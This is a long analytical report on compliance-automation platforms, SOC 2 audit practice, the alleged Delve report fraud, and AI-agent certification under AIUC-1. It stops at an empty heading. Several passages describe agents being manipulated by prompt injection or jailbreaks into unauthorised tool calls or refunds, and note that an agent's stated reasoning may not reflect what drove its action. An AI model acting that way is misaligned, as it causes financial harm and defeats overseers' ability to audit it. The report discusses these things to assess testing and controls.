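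Document and settings checks are the easiest to automate because they are the same for every customer. An engineer can write the password test once and run it on any Amazon account, since Amazon always reports the setting in the same form. A document test needs little more than a file and a date. For a performance test, someone has to write scenarios that suit the product, since a test built for a maths tutor is nearly useless for a bank's loan assistant. They also have to decide what counts as a correct response, get access to the model, and pay to run and grade the test.

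Vendors' marketing sometimes blurs these differences. Secureframe has advertised that alerts about failing cloud tests keep customers' systems in line with NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Cloud tests can do that for access and storage, but hardly for fairness. Drata promises "real-time monitoring of AI-specific controls" in its overview, but its evidence list names 16 AI controls that the platform does not monitor, including "Risk Tolerance" (DCF-807), "Human Oversight over AI Systems" (DCF-810) and the control on bias.

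Drata is right to use an evidence list here instead of an automatic test. No connector can read from a settings page whether a human reviewer has the time and authority to overrule a model, and a test that only appeared to check this would be worse than none. But customers can still offer very different evidence for DCF-810. Drata's examples include a written oversight policy and logs of human reviews, and only the logs show that a review took place. Drata does warn that auditors may request more than its examples.

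### Passing with nothing to check

A test can also pass when there was nothing to measure. Price's *Why a test can show Pass when evidence looks empty* explains that some Secureframe tests fail only if a setting exists and has a bad value, so a test can pass "by design" when the customer never configured the setting. That is reasonable for a rule about databases when the company has no database. The same logic would be dangerous for an AI safeguard, because a test that failed only badly configured content filters would pass a chatbot with no filter.

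Some Vanta tests pass by default because the service being tested has a built-in security setting that customers can't change. If software can't query the service, Vanta relies on the service's own security documentation, so the customer's pass depends on another company's description of itself. Vanta's staff recheck these tests regularly.

Secureframe's "Pass with Upload" feature lets customers override a failing test by uploading evidence. The test then keeps passing until the customer sets an interval or changes the result by hand, and systems that appear later don't reset it. A company could upload proof for its three AI models in January, add a fourth in June, and see no change on the dashboard. Secureframe recommends repairing the connection instead, or scheduling a regular review.

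Each of these rules spares customers many false alarms. An auditor who knows about the rules can check what a pass is based on, but a buyer who sees only the final certificate has no reason to ask.

### How "acceptable risk" becomes a number

Official texts on AI often use words that require judgement, such as "sufficient" and "appropriate". In Govern 1.3 of its framework, NIST asks organisations to determine "the needed level of risk management activities" according to their risk tolerance. Software can't test whether an organisation has reached the "needed" level until someone sets a threshold.

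Vanta's handling of security flaws shows how a control becomes a pass-or-fail test. According to DeLange, in *How Vanta Calculates Vulnerability SLAs*, customers choose how long they have to fix a newly discovered flaw, based on their "policies and risk tolerance". (An SLA, or service-level agreement, is a deadline here.) Vanta's *Managing SLAs* adds that the platform comes with default deadlines, which customers may edit. Customers therefore express their risk tolerance as a number of days.

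The deadline a company sets for fixing a flaw affects what its auditor sees. Vanta's *Test Priorities and SLAs* explains that a test with unresolved items appears in reports, and becomes visible to the auditor, only after the deadline has passed. If one company gives itself 30 days to fix a serious flaw, another gives itself 90, and both take 80, only the first company's auditor sees a failure, even though both companies were exposed for the same length of time. A company can't excuse a late repair by extending the deadline afterwards, because Vanta applies a new deadline only to flaws found after the change.

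Customers may set stricter rules than the default, but they have few reasons to. Vanta's developer guide says that the built-in tests reflect Vanta's own reading of each requirement, which it describes as "usually the audit floor", meaning roughly the least that an auditor will accept. Customers can switch off a built-in test but can't edit it. If the built-in test accepts any second factor, for example, a company that wants to require physical security keys has to write a custom test. It may need to pay for a higher plan, and it must then maintain the rule and explain it to the auditor. It is hard to find out how many customers do this, but keeping the default is clearly less work, so the minimum for passing an audit easily becomes the company's actual policy.

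Drata's tests contain many such numbers. Test 229 fails if a login to Amazon's cloud has gone unused for more than 45 days, Test 232 requires access keys to be less than 90 days old, and Test 111 checks that logs are kept for 365 days. All three limits are sensible, though a security engineer could probably defend 30 or 60 days for the unused login just as well.

AI thresholds have much less established practice behind them. For DCF-807, "Risk Tolerance", Drata suggests uploading a statement, approved by the company's leadership, that includes thresholds for deployment, or alternatively meeting minutes. A company might decide to release a model if it gives a harmful answer in fewer than 1% of test conversations. That threshold could be fine for a tool that suggests email subject lines but would be far too high for one that answers questions about drug doses. The makers of both tools could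 upload a signed statement containing the same 1% threshold.

### What 2,000 clean runs prove

A perfect score on a performance test also doesn't prove that the system is perfect. A vendor might run its customer-service agent through 2,000 independent scenarios without a failure. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0015, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.15%. A shortcut called the rule of three estimates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs.

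An agent with a failure rate of 0.15% would fail 1,500 times in a million uses. The test can't rule that out.

| Clean runs, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Whether 1,500 failures are tolerable depends on the kind of failure. A shop could tolerate 1,500 clumsy replies, but that many leaked patient records would be unacceptable at a hospital.

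A vendor and an auditor could both describe their rule as "a 1% threshold" and disagree about whether the agent passed. Suppose it fails 15 of the 2,000 scenarios, or 0.75%. It passes if only the observed rate has to be below 1%. But the 95% upper bound is about 1.15%, so the test hasn't shown that the true rate is below the limit. A stricter rule would require the upper bound to be under 1%, which would allow at most 12 failures in 2,000 runs.

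These figures assume the scenarios are independent, but test designers often write a few situations and reword them many times. If the 2,000 scenarios are 40 versions each of 50 situations, and the agent treats all versions of a situation alike, the test provides only 50 independent observations. The upper bound is then about 6%, 40 times as high as it would be with 2,000 independent scenarios.

The scenarios also have to resemble real use. Suppose they are all in English, but a tenth of the agent's customers write in Spanish, and the agent fails 5% of the time in Spanish. Spanish conversations alone would produce 5,000 failures in a million uses, over three times what the bound allows. Adding more English scenarios would make the bound look tighter without detecting those failures.

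Attackers make matters worse because they deliberately search for inputs that work, so the average failure rate is of little help. Suppose one in every thousand distinct attack prompts works, a rate the clean test can't rule out. Someone who tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it or post it online.

The bound also applies only to the version tested, because a new model, a changed system prompt or access to another tool can alter the agent's behaviour. AIUC-1's quarterly adversarial testing limits how old a result can get, but a vendor can still ship several updates in a quarter. Retesting helps only if the scenarios are new. If a vendor trains its model on the scenarios it failed and then runs them again, the model will probably pass them all, which mostly shows that it has learned those answers.

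For all these problems, 2,000 well-chosen scenarios teach a buyer far more about how an AI agent behaves than 2,000 laptops with encrypted disks.

### Legal interpretation inside the software

Law professor Kenneth Bamberger's "Technologies of Compliance" (2010) raised concerns about compliance software long before AI certificates existed. It grew out of financial regulation, where regulators had increasingly told banks to manage their own risks and banks had automated much of the work. According to Caroline Bradley's 2009 review for Jotwell, Bamberger argues that programmers who turn a law into code have to choose what the law means. Regulators may have deliberately written a principle to leave room for judgement, but the code turns it into a fixed rule. The people involved come from different fields and communicate imperfectly, so even the bank's managers may not fully understand what the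 software has changed. Unlike legislatures and agencies, which make law in public, the "private third-parties" who make these choices are "invisible to regulators".

Ari Waldman argued much the same about privacy law in "Outsourcing Privacy" (2021). A company that buys software to comply with a privacy law also adopts the vendor's reading of that law, often without realising that other readings were possible.

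Vanta's guide fits this description well. It assures customers that, for common kinds of data, "you don't need to know what 'compliant' means" because Vanta has already encoded what auditors expect. That is a good reason for a small company with no compliance staff to buy the product, but Bamberger would see it as an example of the problem.

A written test is easier to inspect and correct than an auditor's private judgement. Two auditors can disagree about whether a policy is "appropriate", and neither may leave a record of why. A written test gives the same result to everyone who runs it on the same data. Vanta's *Automate more of your compliance program with custom tests* promises customers and auditors a closer look at how each automated test works. Customers can't change a custom test once they have saved it. If they want a different rule, they have to edit a copy, and Vanta keeps the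 original. Outsiders can sometimes check the logic and object to it too. For example, anyone can read in Drata's help pages that the test for an independent board checks for biographies.

The reply is convincing for passwords and encryption, where nearly everyone agrees on what the test should measure. It is weaker for human oversight or fairness, because often nobody has managed to write the most important part of the duty as a rule. For example, an auditor who sits with the reviewers for an afternoon might see them approve every recommendation in four seconds, a problem that would not show up in a log with all its fields filled in.

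When Vanta revises a control, the built-in tests change with it, so Vanta can correct or spread a bad interpretation across all its customers at once. Customers have little reason to inspect the tests because they mainly want to pass, and the buyers of their products usually can't log in to see them. Bamberger's proposals included more transparency and regulators with better technical skills. A regulator could start by asking the platforms for their test logic and default thresholds and comparing them with the rule, which is far easier than reconstructing how hundreds of auditors interpreted it.

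## How auditors adopt a vendor's controls: the practice of SOC 2

A compliance platform can report that a company passes the platform's tests, but business customers usually want a report signed by an outsider. In the American software industry, this is normally a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm attests to how a company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, writes the criteria. Accountants have issued SOC reports for 15 years, so these reports offer far more evidence than the new AI certificates about what happens when software vendors supply the controls that auditors test.

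### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

SOC 2 grew out of SAS 70, a standard that the AICPA issued in 1992 for audits of financial statements. If a manufacturer outsourced its payroll, its auditors needed to know whether the payroll firm's figures were reliable. Under SAS 70, the payroll firm chose its own control objectives, and one auditor could examine its controls and write a report for the auditors of all the firm's customers.

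Data centres and software companies later began advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified". The standard offered no certification and contained no security criteria, so a company could get a clean report on objectives that had little to do with security. The AICPA introduced SOC reports in 2011, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in its own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. SOC 1 kept SAS 70's financial purpose. SOC 2 covered security and related subjects and had fixed criteria, so a company could no longer write its own benchmark, though it could still choose its own controls.

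### The examination, step by step

Suppose a twelve-person company sells an AI phone receptionist to dental clinics, and a large chain wants a SOC 2 report before it signs a contract.

The company first decides which of the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria apply. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report includes security. Cybernion's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* explains that a company adds the others only where it has made commitments to customers. The security category has 33 criteria, numbered CC1.1 to CC9.2. IAS Plus' *AICPA proposed revision of trust services criteria* records that the AICPA adapted many of them from COSO 2013, a framework that companies mostly use for controls over financial reporting. As a result, SOC 2 reports start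 with the board of directors, even though their subject is data security.

Management then chooses controls. To meet CC6.1, which is about protecting systems and information from unauthorised access, the receptionist company might require multi-factor authentication and review everyone's access each quarter.

Management then writes the system description, which covers what the product does, which suppliers it depends on and what security measures are in place. The description sets the limits of the audit. If it leaves out the module that reads patients' insurance details, the auditor probably won't test that module. Management signs a statement that the description is accurate.

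The company also chooses between two types of report. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A control switched on the day before the audit can pass a Type I audit but not a Type II audit.

An auditor can test a control by asking staff about it, watching them work, inspecting records or repeating the procedure. For the quarterly access reviews, an auditor might select two quarters, read the review records and check that people who had left no longer had accounts. Asking staff takes the least effort but gives the weakest evidence, and the Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed reports can rely on it too heavily.

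Finally, the auditor writes an opinion. A clean (or "unqualified") opinion means the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met the criteria. A qualified opinion means they did so except in some important respect. The report also lists exceptions, such as one missed access review, but the opinion can still be clean if there are only a few minor ones. Vendors often call the result "SOC 2 compliance", a term that, as the Journal of Accountancy notes, is never used in the examination itself.

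### Where the template enters

Cybernion tells newcomers looking for an official checklist of SOC 2 controls that "It does not exist." The closest thing is the points of focus, which the AICPA attaches to each criterion as considerations. But a company doesn't need a control for every one. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the company and the auditor should decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

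The founder of the receptionist company has 33 criteria to meet and no list of controls. The founder can get one in an afternoon by adopting a compliance platform's default list. For a company without security staff, that list is probably better than anything the founder would have written.

The auditor is then supposed to consider whether those controls are adequate for a company that handles dental records. But the company has already organised its work around the platform's list, and the evidence is sorted by the platform's control numbers. Dozens of similar companies have also passed with the same list, so an auditor who wants something more has to explain why this client is different.

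Published mappings can make the auditor's judgement look unnecessary. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) AICPA 2017 Trust Services Criteria (TSC)* (2025) pairs criterion A1.1, on processing capacity, with the framework's own control CAP-01 and gives the match a strength of 10. Instead of quoting the criterion, the row refers readers to the AICPA's document for the "specific control wording", although A1.1 is a criterion, not a control. CAP-01 calls for mechanisms to implement capacity management controls. A concert-ticket site and a dental receptionist could both have these, and the ticket site's could still be inadequate on the morning a big tour goes on sale. The auditor still has to judge whether each company's controls meet the criterion, because the table can't show that.

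### Why the platform's list is cheap to audit

Auditors save a lot of time by accepting a platform's format. They can now open a shared dashboard instead of going through the dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets a client used to send. Each control has the same ID number and the same kind of evidence for every client on the platform, so a junior auditor who has tested it 50 times can test it again quickly.

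A fixed fee strengthens the preference for standard controls. If an audit firm charges $8,000 and values its staff's time at $200 an hour, it has 40 hours for the whole job. That might be enough for a client with the usual controls. But if the client has replaced a default control with a better one, the auditor must read it, design a test and work out what counts as evidence. Three hours of this work costs the firm $600 that it can't bill. The client gets no visible credit for the better control either, because its customers see a clean opinion in both cases.

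Platforms also bring auditors clients. Most platforms aren't accounting firms and can't sign a SOC 2 report, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and refer customers to them. The Journal of Accountancy reports that there are dozens of these platforms and that some referral marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. In the same article, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described one result: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same".

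O'Brien has a commercial interest in that complaint. The article quotes four members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, all of whom work for audit firms that compete with the cheap, fast ones. The platforms answer that they have opened SOC 2 to companies that couldn't have managed it before, which is surely true of many start-ups. But low prices don't explain why reports on different companies would be identical, and an auditor can use a shared dashboard without copying the last client's risk assessment.

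### The AICPA's independence rules

The AICPA allows auditors to do business with platforms but holds that some terms threaten the auditor's independence or objectivity, as the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* set out in April 2026. If the platform is a "responsible party" for something within the scope of the examination, the auditor must be independent of both the platform and the client. Otherwise, the auditor has to identify the threats, decide whether they are significant, and apply safeguards. If no safeguard is good enough, the auditor should turn down the work.

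| Arrangement with the platform | Why it is a problem |
|---|---|
| The platform refers a large share of the auditor's clients, or has an exclusive deal | The auditor may hesitate to upset the source of its income |
| The platform sells the audit as part of a package and sets the fee | The auditor must set the audit fee, and independence may suffer if someone else controls it |
| The platform imposes a fixed deadline | The auditor may have to stop before collecting enough evidence |
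| The platform may sit in on the auditor's talks with the client | It could influence the examination |
| The auditor pays the platform for access to evidence | The auditor may not be able to get all the evidence it needs |
| A contract forbids the auditor to "disparage" the platform | The auditor may be unable to tell the client about a problem |
| The platform promises a "100% pass rate" | The auditor answers for misleading advertising of its services, even by others |

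An auditor may charge less because it knows a platform well, but it may not use the platform's other services to justify the fee. It must also tell its client in writing about any referral fees.

These rules are sensible, but they depend heavily on auditors judging themselves. The article gives no percentage at which referrals become too concentrated, so a firm that gets 30% of its clients from one platform and a firm that gets 90% can each conclude that its own safeguards are adequate. Disclosing referral fees to the client also informs the wrong party if the aim is trust, because the client probably knows that the platform recommended the auditor, while the chain of dental clinics that reads the report may not.

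The AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) followed on 13 April with a longer guide to these arrangements. Separate revisions clarifying the independence requirements for attestation work in general took effect on 15 June, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*.

### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a compliance platform founded in 2023, of doing far more than supplying templates (DeepDelver, 2026). The central allegation is that Delve itself wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without real checks. The writer claimed to work for one of Delve's customers and to have analysed files from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to customers' audit reports. Delve denies the allegation.

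The leak contained 494 SOC 2 files, which Delve calls drafts. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them, and alleged that the files were nearly identical except for a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart. Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, because hundreds of small software companies on one platform may well run similar systems.

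The 259 Type II files are more troubling. All of them stated, in a sentence missing the same word, that the auditor could not test how the company responded to security incidents because there had been none. They also all reported no significant changes in key personnel and no departing customers. If only 200 of the files belonged to separate, real companies, and each company had a 1% chance of an incident during its audit period, there would still be a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of them had one. But if each company had a 5% chance of losing a customer, the chance that all 200 kept every customer would be about 1 in 28,500. The 1% and 5% figures are only illustrative, but young software companies rarely keep every customer.

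Even more oddly, all 259 files stated that the auditor could not test the control requiring the company to have cybersecurity insurance, because there had been no cyber incidents. An auditor can check this control by reading the policy.

DeepDelver also described drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion, although the customer had not yet filled in its company description. If that account is accurate, these drafts are the most serious evidence, because an auditor can't have examined a system that nobody had described yet. One draft allegedly had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion.

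There are reasons to treat this evidence with caution. DeepDelver is anonymous and admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when buyers relied on them. That gives DeepDelver inside knowledge, but also a motive to blame Delve. Some of the files were clearly test runs, with entries like "sdf" for the company name. Drafts can also change before an auditor signs them, though DeepDelver replies that the final reports Delve's customers published matched the drafts except for the auditor's digital signature, and shows comparisons for two companies.

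Delve's chief executive told customers in an email that the accusations were "falsified claims" and that their audit reports were valid. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* says the company argued on 20 March that overlap between reports is expected because most modern platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls. The company called its templates "starting points only" and said that customers were responsible for finalising their own materials. AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception* quotes the company's response to the charge of fake evidence, which was that draft templates "are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'".

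That distinction is a real one, and it helps to apply it to each part of a report separately.

| Part of the work | Ordinary use of a template | What DeepDelver alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | The company adapts a standard policy to what it does | Customers accepted policies describing measures they didn't have |
| Evidence | A blank form for recording a board meeting | Ready-made minutes of meetings that never happened |
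| System description | Standard headings and some shared wording | The same text for almost every customer |
| Tests and conclusions | The auditor reuses its own test procedures and writes up what it found | Delve wrote the results before the auditor had examined anything |

Delve's defence works well for shared controls and standard headings, but it would not excuse invented minutes or results written in advance, if those happened, because no accepted practice allows either. A customer who clicked "accept" on false minutes would share the blame.

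The start-up accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve by 9 April, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). This business decision doesn't establish that the allegations are true. State boards of accountancy can discipline the accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them, which could include Delve's customers.

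### Peer review, and why one report is not enough

The AICPA had published its concerns about fast reports a month before DeepDelver's post, and its 2026 articles on ethics and peer review don't name Delve. The articles' main practical result is a change to peer review, in which accountants inspect other accounting firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that if a firm doesn't adapt its work to each client and produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, its engagements are "nonconforming", meaning that they fail professional standards in some material way.

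Peer reviewers now have to look at how a firm uses outside platforms and whether its timetables are believable. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. Where the risk looks high, the reviewer often pulls about five SOC 2 files from different partners and compares them with one another and with earlier years. Since 1 June, AICPA staff have planned to contact review leaders early and help them choose files. Maner Costerisan's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* mentions an earlier alert, from December 2022, on the particular risks of SOC work.

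Comparing files is the right test because a copied report can look good on its own, but a buyer normally receives only one report. The chain of clinics could read the receptionist company's report from cover to cover without discovering that 200 other companies had the same one. It could look for signs of copying, such as a description that never mentions telephones or patients, or an explanation that doesn't fit the control beside it. It could also ask for the audit firm's peer review results. A large customer that has collected reports from 50 suppliers, however, could run the AICPA's comparison itself in an hour.

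Peer reviewers will also need some judgement, because two small companies that use the same cloud provider and platform might legitimately have the same controls and sample size. But identical risk assessments are much harder to defend if one company stores dental records and the other sells wedding invitations.

### Fitting AI into criteria written in 2017

As of August 2026, auditors were still using criteria from 2017 with points of focus from 2022 (Tevora, 2026). They therefore have to assess AI products against criteria written before large language models were on sale. A Japanese article on the blind spots this creates, *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点* (三村, 2026), identifies CC6.1 to CC6.3 on access, CC8.1 on changes to systems, and CC9.2 on suppliers.

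Access controls are the easiest to adapt, but an audit can still miss problems with them. Suppose the AI receptionist logs in to a clinic's booking system with the office manager's account. The access list shows one authorised manager with multi-factor authentication, so the control passes. But everything the agent does is logged under the manager's name, and if the manager leaves, someone may keep the account open so that the phones still get answered. An auditor who knows about agents would ask for a separate identity with fewer permissions, but a standard access test doesn't require this.

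Changes to the AI receptionist are harder to audit. A software company normally reviews and tests new code before releasing it, and auditors have checked this for years. But an employee might rewrite the receptionist's instructions on a settings page without touching the code, and alter its behaviour more than a month of programming would. Whether this counts as a "change" under CC8.1 depends on how management wrote its control. The model's supplier may also update the model. Auditors usually check a supplier by reading its SOC 2 report, which mostly covers how it protects data rather than how well its model answers calls.

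A security-only SOC 2 report doesn't normally cover the quality of the AI's answers. The closest category is processing integrity, which covers whether a system's output is complete and accurate, but it is optional. An auditor could correctly issue a clean security report for an AI receptionist that booked one caller in twenty for the wrong treatment.

Large audit firms are trying to widen the examination. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for a training session, includes model reliability, bias and explainability among the risks to consider, along with whether the audit team has the skills to assess them. The team's skills deserve more attention than they get, because someone who has spent ten years checking access lists may not know whether 200 test calls are enough for an AI receptionist, and will be tempted to accept whatever threshold the platform or the client suggests.

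### The 2026 exposure drafts

In October 2026 the AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria for comment. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (inputs that trick a model into misbehaving), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, and automated decisions. The SOC 2 Working Group will accept comments until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt it earlier. An engagement that begins in mid-December 2027 could still use the old criteria, so buyers may be reading reports without the AI points well into 2028.

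The draft also merges, removes, adds and rewords criteria, whereas the AICPA's 2022 revision changed the points of focus but not the criteria (EY, 2022). Publishers will have to redo every crosswalk that cites the current numbering, including the Secure Controls Framework's.

The AI items are points of focus, so the dental receptionist company could get a clean report without a specific control against prompt manipulation if its auditor thought the other controls were adequate. But if platforms turn each point into a default control, most customers will probably keep the defaults, and points that were left to the auditor's judgement will become requirements in practice.

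Two other sets of drafts affect the same reports. In November the AICPA proposed changes to the criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). This matters for AI because a buyer would expect the description to show which parts of a product use a model. Earlier in the year, in February and March, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board issued drafts that would revise the attestation standards, the rules accountants follow in this kind of work. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* gives 30 June as the deadline for comments on both.

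### Influence or resemblance

Several of the new points of focus resemble what vendors were already selling. Drata's list of controls includes an AI governance policy and human oversight of AI systems, and AIUC-1 includes adversarial testing of AI agents. The resemblance alone does not show that the AICPA copied its points from the vendors.

A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that everyone was reading the same public documents. NIST's 2023 framework already covered governance, monitoring and security testing. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, names data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, and has separate articles on training data and on disclosing AI-generated content. A committee could have drawn up much the same list from these two texts without ever seeing a compliance platform.

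Some people had the opportunity to influence the draft. The Working Group includes people from audit firms that will sell examinations under the new criteria. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the AICPA's partnership with the company behind AIUC-1 ten days before Umesh's article. Neither fact shows that a vendor's control became a point of focus. Better evidence would be a point of focus that shares distinctive wording with a vendor's earlier control, or a drafting record showing that the vendor asked for it. The comments due by 15 January may provide some of this evidence, since a platform that wants the final criteria to match its product has a reason to comment.

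## The AI certificates now on sale and the mappings behind them

The AICPA's partner in its October 2026 announcement is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), based in San Francisco. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It argued that businesses were holding back from AI agents because they couldn't tell which ones to trust or who would be responsible if one caused damage. AIUC offers certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, and insurance for certified agents.

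Most other certificates that AI companies buy are about how a company runs itself. To get an AIUC-1 certificate, a company also has to let someone attack its product.

### Six domains and 51 requirements

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, by the count in Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial reference table. The table has columns for whether each requirement is mandatory or optional, how often it applies, and which other frameworks it relates to. The requirements fall into six domains, and Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) explains what each one covers:

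- Data and privacy: policies on customer data, access controls, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training.
- Security: adversarial testing, monitoring, and defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules).
- Safety: outside testing, monitoring, and human review of harmful outputs.
- Reliability: testing for hallucinations and for unauthorised tool calls. A tool call is an agent's request to another program, for example to issue a payment.
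- Accountability: named owners, approval processes, plans for AI failures, and checks on suppliers.
- Society: guardrails against using the agent for cyberattacks or in ways that threaten national security.

A requirement can contain several numbered controls, so there are more than 51 controls. Because the standard changes every quarter, two vendors certified in the same year may have met different versions.

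Guests from AIUC and Schellman discussed the evidence on a podcast episode, *AIUC-1*. The episode's summary lists three types of evidence: adversarial tests, technical controls (which involve code review) and policies. These resemble a compliance platform's performance, setting and document tests. According to the summary, nobody can turn AIUC-1 into a cheap commodity, because an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or fails them.

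That argument is good for prompt injection but weaker for the certificate as a whole. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the judgement-based categories of the Safety and Society domains. Schellman lists outside testing under Safety, so the warning presumably applies to only some of the controls there. A school buying a tutoring agent would still want to know which of the agent's Safety controls had been tested and which rested on a written policy.

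### One requirement, from the risk to the evidence

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that coordinates financial regulators, asked for views on draft sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. AIUC published a worked example in its *Response to Consultation*. The risk in the example is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The controls are meant to restrict the agent to approved tools and its assigned limits.

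The evidence comes from four controls under requirement D003. For D003.1, the company shows how it has configured the system to authorise and validate tool use. For D003.2, it shows its limits on the rate or size of transactions, and for D003.3 it keeps records of the agent's tool calls. D003.4 is human approval for sensitive actions, which AIUC's example includes only "where selected as a supplemental control". For D004.1, testers then try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope.

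The FSB's draft covers much the same subjects. AIUC says the draft already recognises tool access, transaction controls, action-level monitoring, human-approval boundaries and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). Someone could fill in a crosswalk between the two texts in a few minutes, and every row would be reasonable except the one for human approval. If D003.4 is optional, a company can satisfy the rest of D003 without any person approving anything, so that row should record a partial match.

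Another weakness is that the company sets its own limits under D003.2. If a retailer caps its agent at $500 per refund and 20 refunds an hour, a fraudster who persuades the agent to accept false claims could take $10,000 an hour without the agent exceeding its authority. With a cap of $50 per refund, the loss would be $1,000 an hour. In either case, the retailer has a limit to show the auditor. D004.1 might catch the fraud, depending on whether the testers count accepting a false claim within the limits as a failure.

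AIUC acknowledges that the evidence doesn't settle whether such a loss is acceptable. In its example, the assessor reports the acceptance criteria, the findings, any retest and the remaining risk, and the institution decides whether the agent falls within its risk appetite.

AIUC's response also gives good advice on what should count as evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the FSB's draft suggests logging it. AIUC objects that this reasoning may not be what produced the action, which the FSB concedes in an annex to the draft. AIUC recommends instead recording what the agent did, including which tools it called, what permissions it used, and whether a person approved or overrode the action. An auditor can check those records against the payment system, but has no similar way to check an agent's explanation that it followed the refund policy.

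### Who tests, who audits and who chooses the agent

According to Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has also written about SOC 2, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors, and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. The audit firms collect evidence and write reports.

AIUC also helps companies prepare. According to Schellman, AIUC's team first assesses where the company falls short, then works with it on the missing policies, practices and technical safeguards. AIUC then runs the adversarial tests, and the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms to the standard. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Schellman stresses that it acts as an assessor, never as a consultant, but this assurance covers only Schellman's part of the work. Critics see a conflict of interest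 in AIUC's many roles. AIUC's founders reply that bad certificates would cost their insurance business money.

As with SOC 2, the vendor chooses its auditor. It also decides what counts as an AI agent and which tools and data flows to include in the certification, because, as Zeltser points out, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". A software company might have one agent that answers billing questions, another that issues refunds and a third that runs commands on customers' databases. It could certify only the billing agent and put the badge on its home page.

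Schellman reports that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. That is the right order, but a company that needs a certificate quickly has a reason to start with the agent that is easiest to certify.

An AI certificate can cover as little as a single tool. In August 2026 KPMG announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm with an AIUC-1 certificate, which covers only a tool called aIQ Capture. According to CFO Dive, this agent interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work. A client who saw only the headline could easily assume the certificate covered KPMG's other AI tools too.

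### The tests and the quarterly retests

KPMG (2026) reports that aIQ Capture underwent more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations, unsafe content, prompt injection and conversations about high-risk subjects. If an agent passed all 900 of a set of independent tests, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its overall failure rate at about 0.33%. The bound for any single risk is higher because only some of the tests address it. If 150 of the 900 were prompt injections, the bound for those would be 2%.

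KPMG was more modest about its certification than most companies that announce one. CFO Dive quotes the firm's Aisha Tahirkheli as calling it "evidence of rigor" but saying it doesn't eliminate risk.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, but the audit is annual. Zeltser cautions that the certificate reflects only the audit, so buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results. The retests are still a clear advantage over a scheme that checks an AI system once a year or never.

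But a vendor can change its agent between retests, and AIUC itself advised the FSB that institutions should reassess an agent after any material change. Its examples include a new model version, an edited system prompt, an extra tool, wider permissions and a new group of customers.

AIUC suggests retesting only the parts that a change affects, which would keep the cost down. It also recommends recording the exact configuration tested, the criteria version, the open findings and the events that should trigger another review. This record is far more useful to a buyer than the badge, so buyers should ask certified vendors for it.

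### Mapping to threats and mapping to laws

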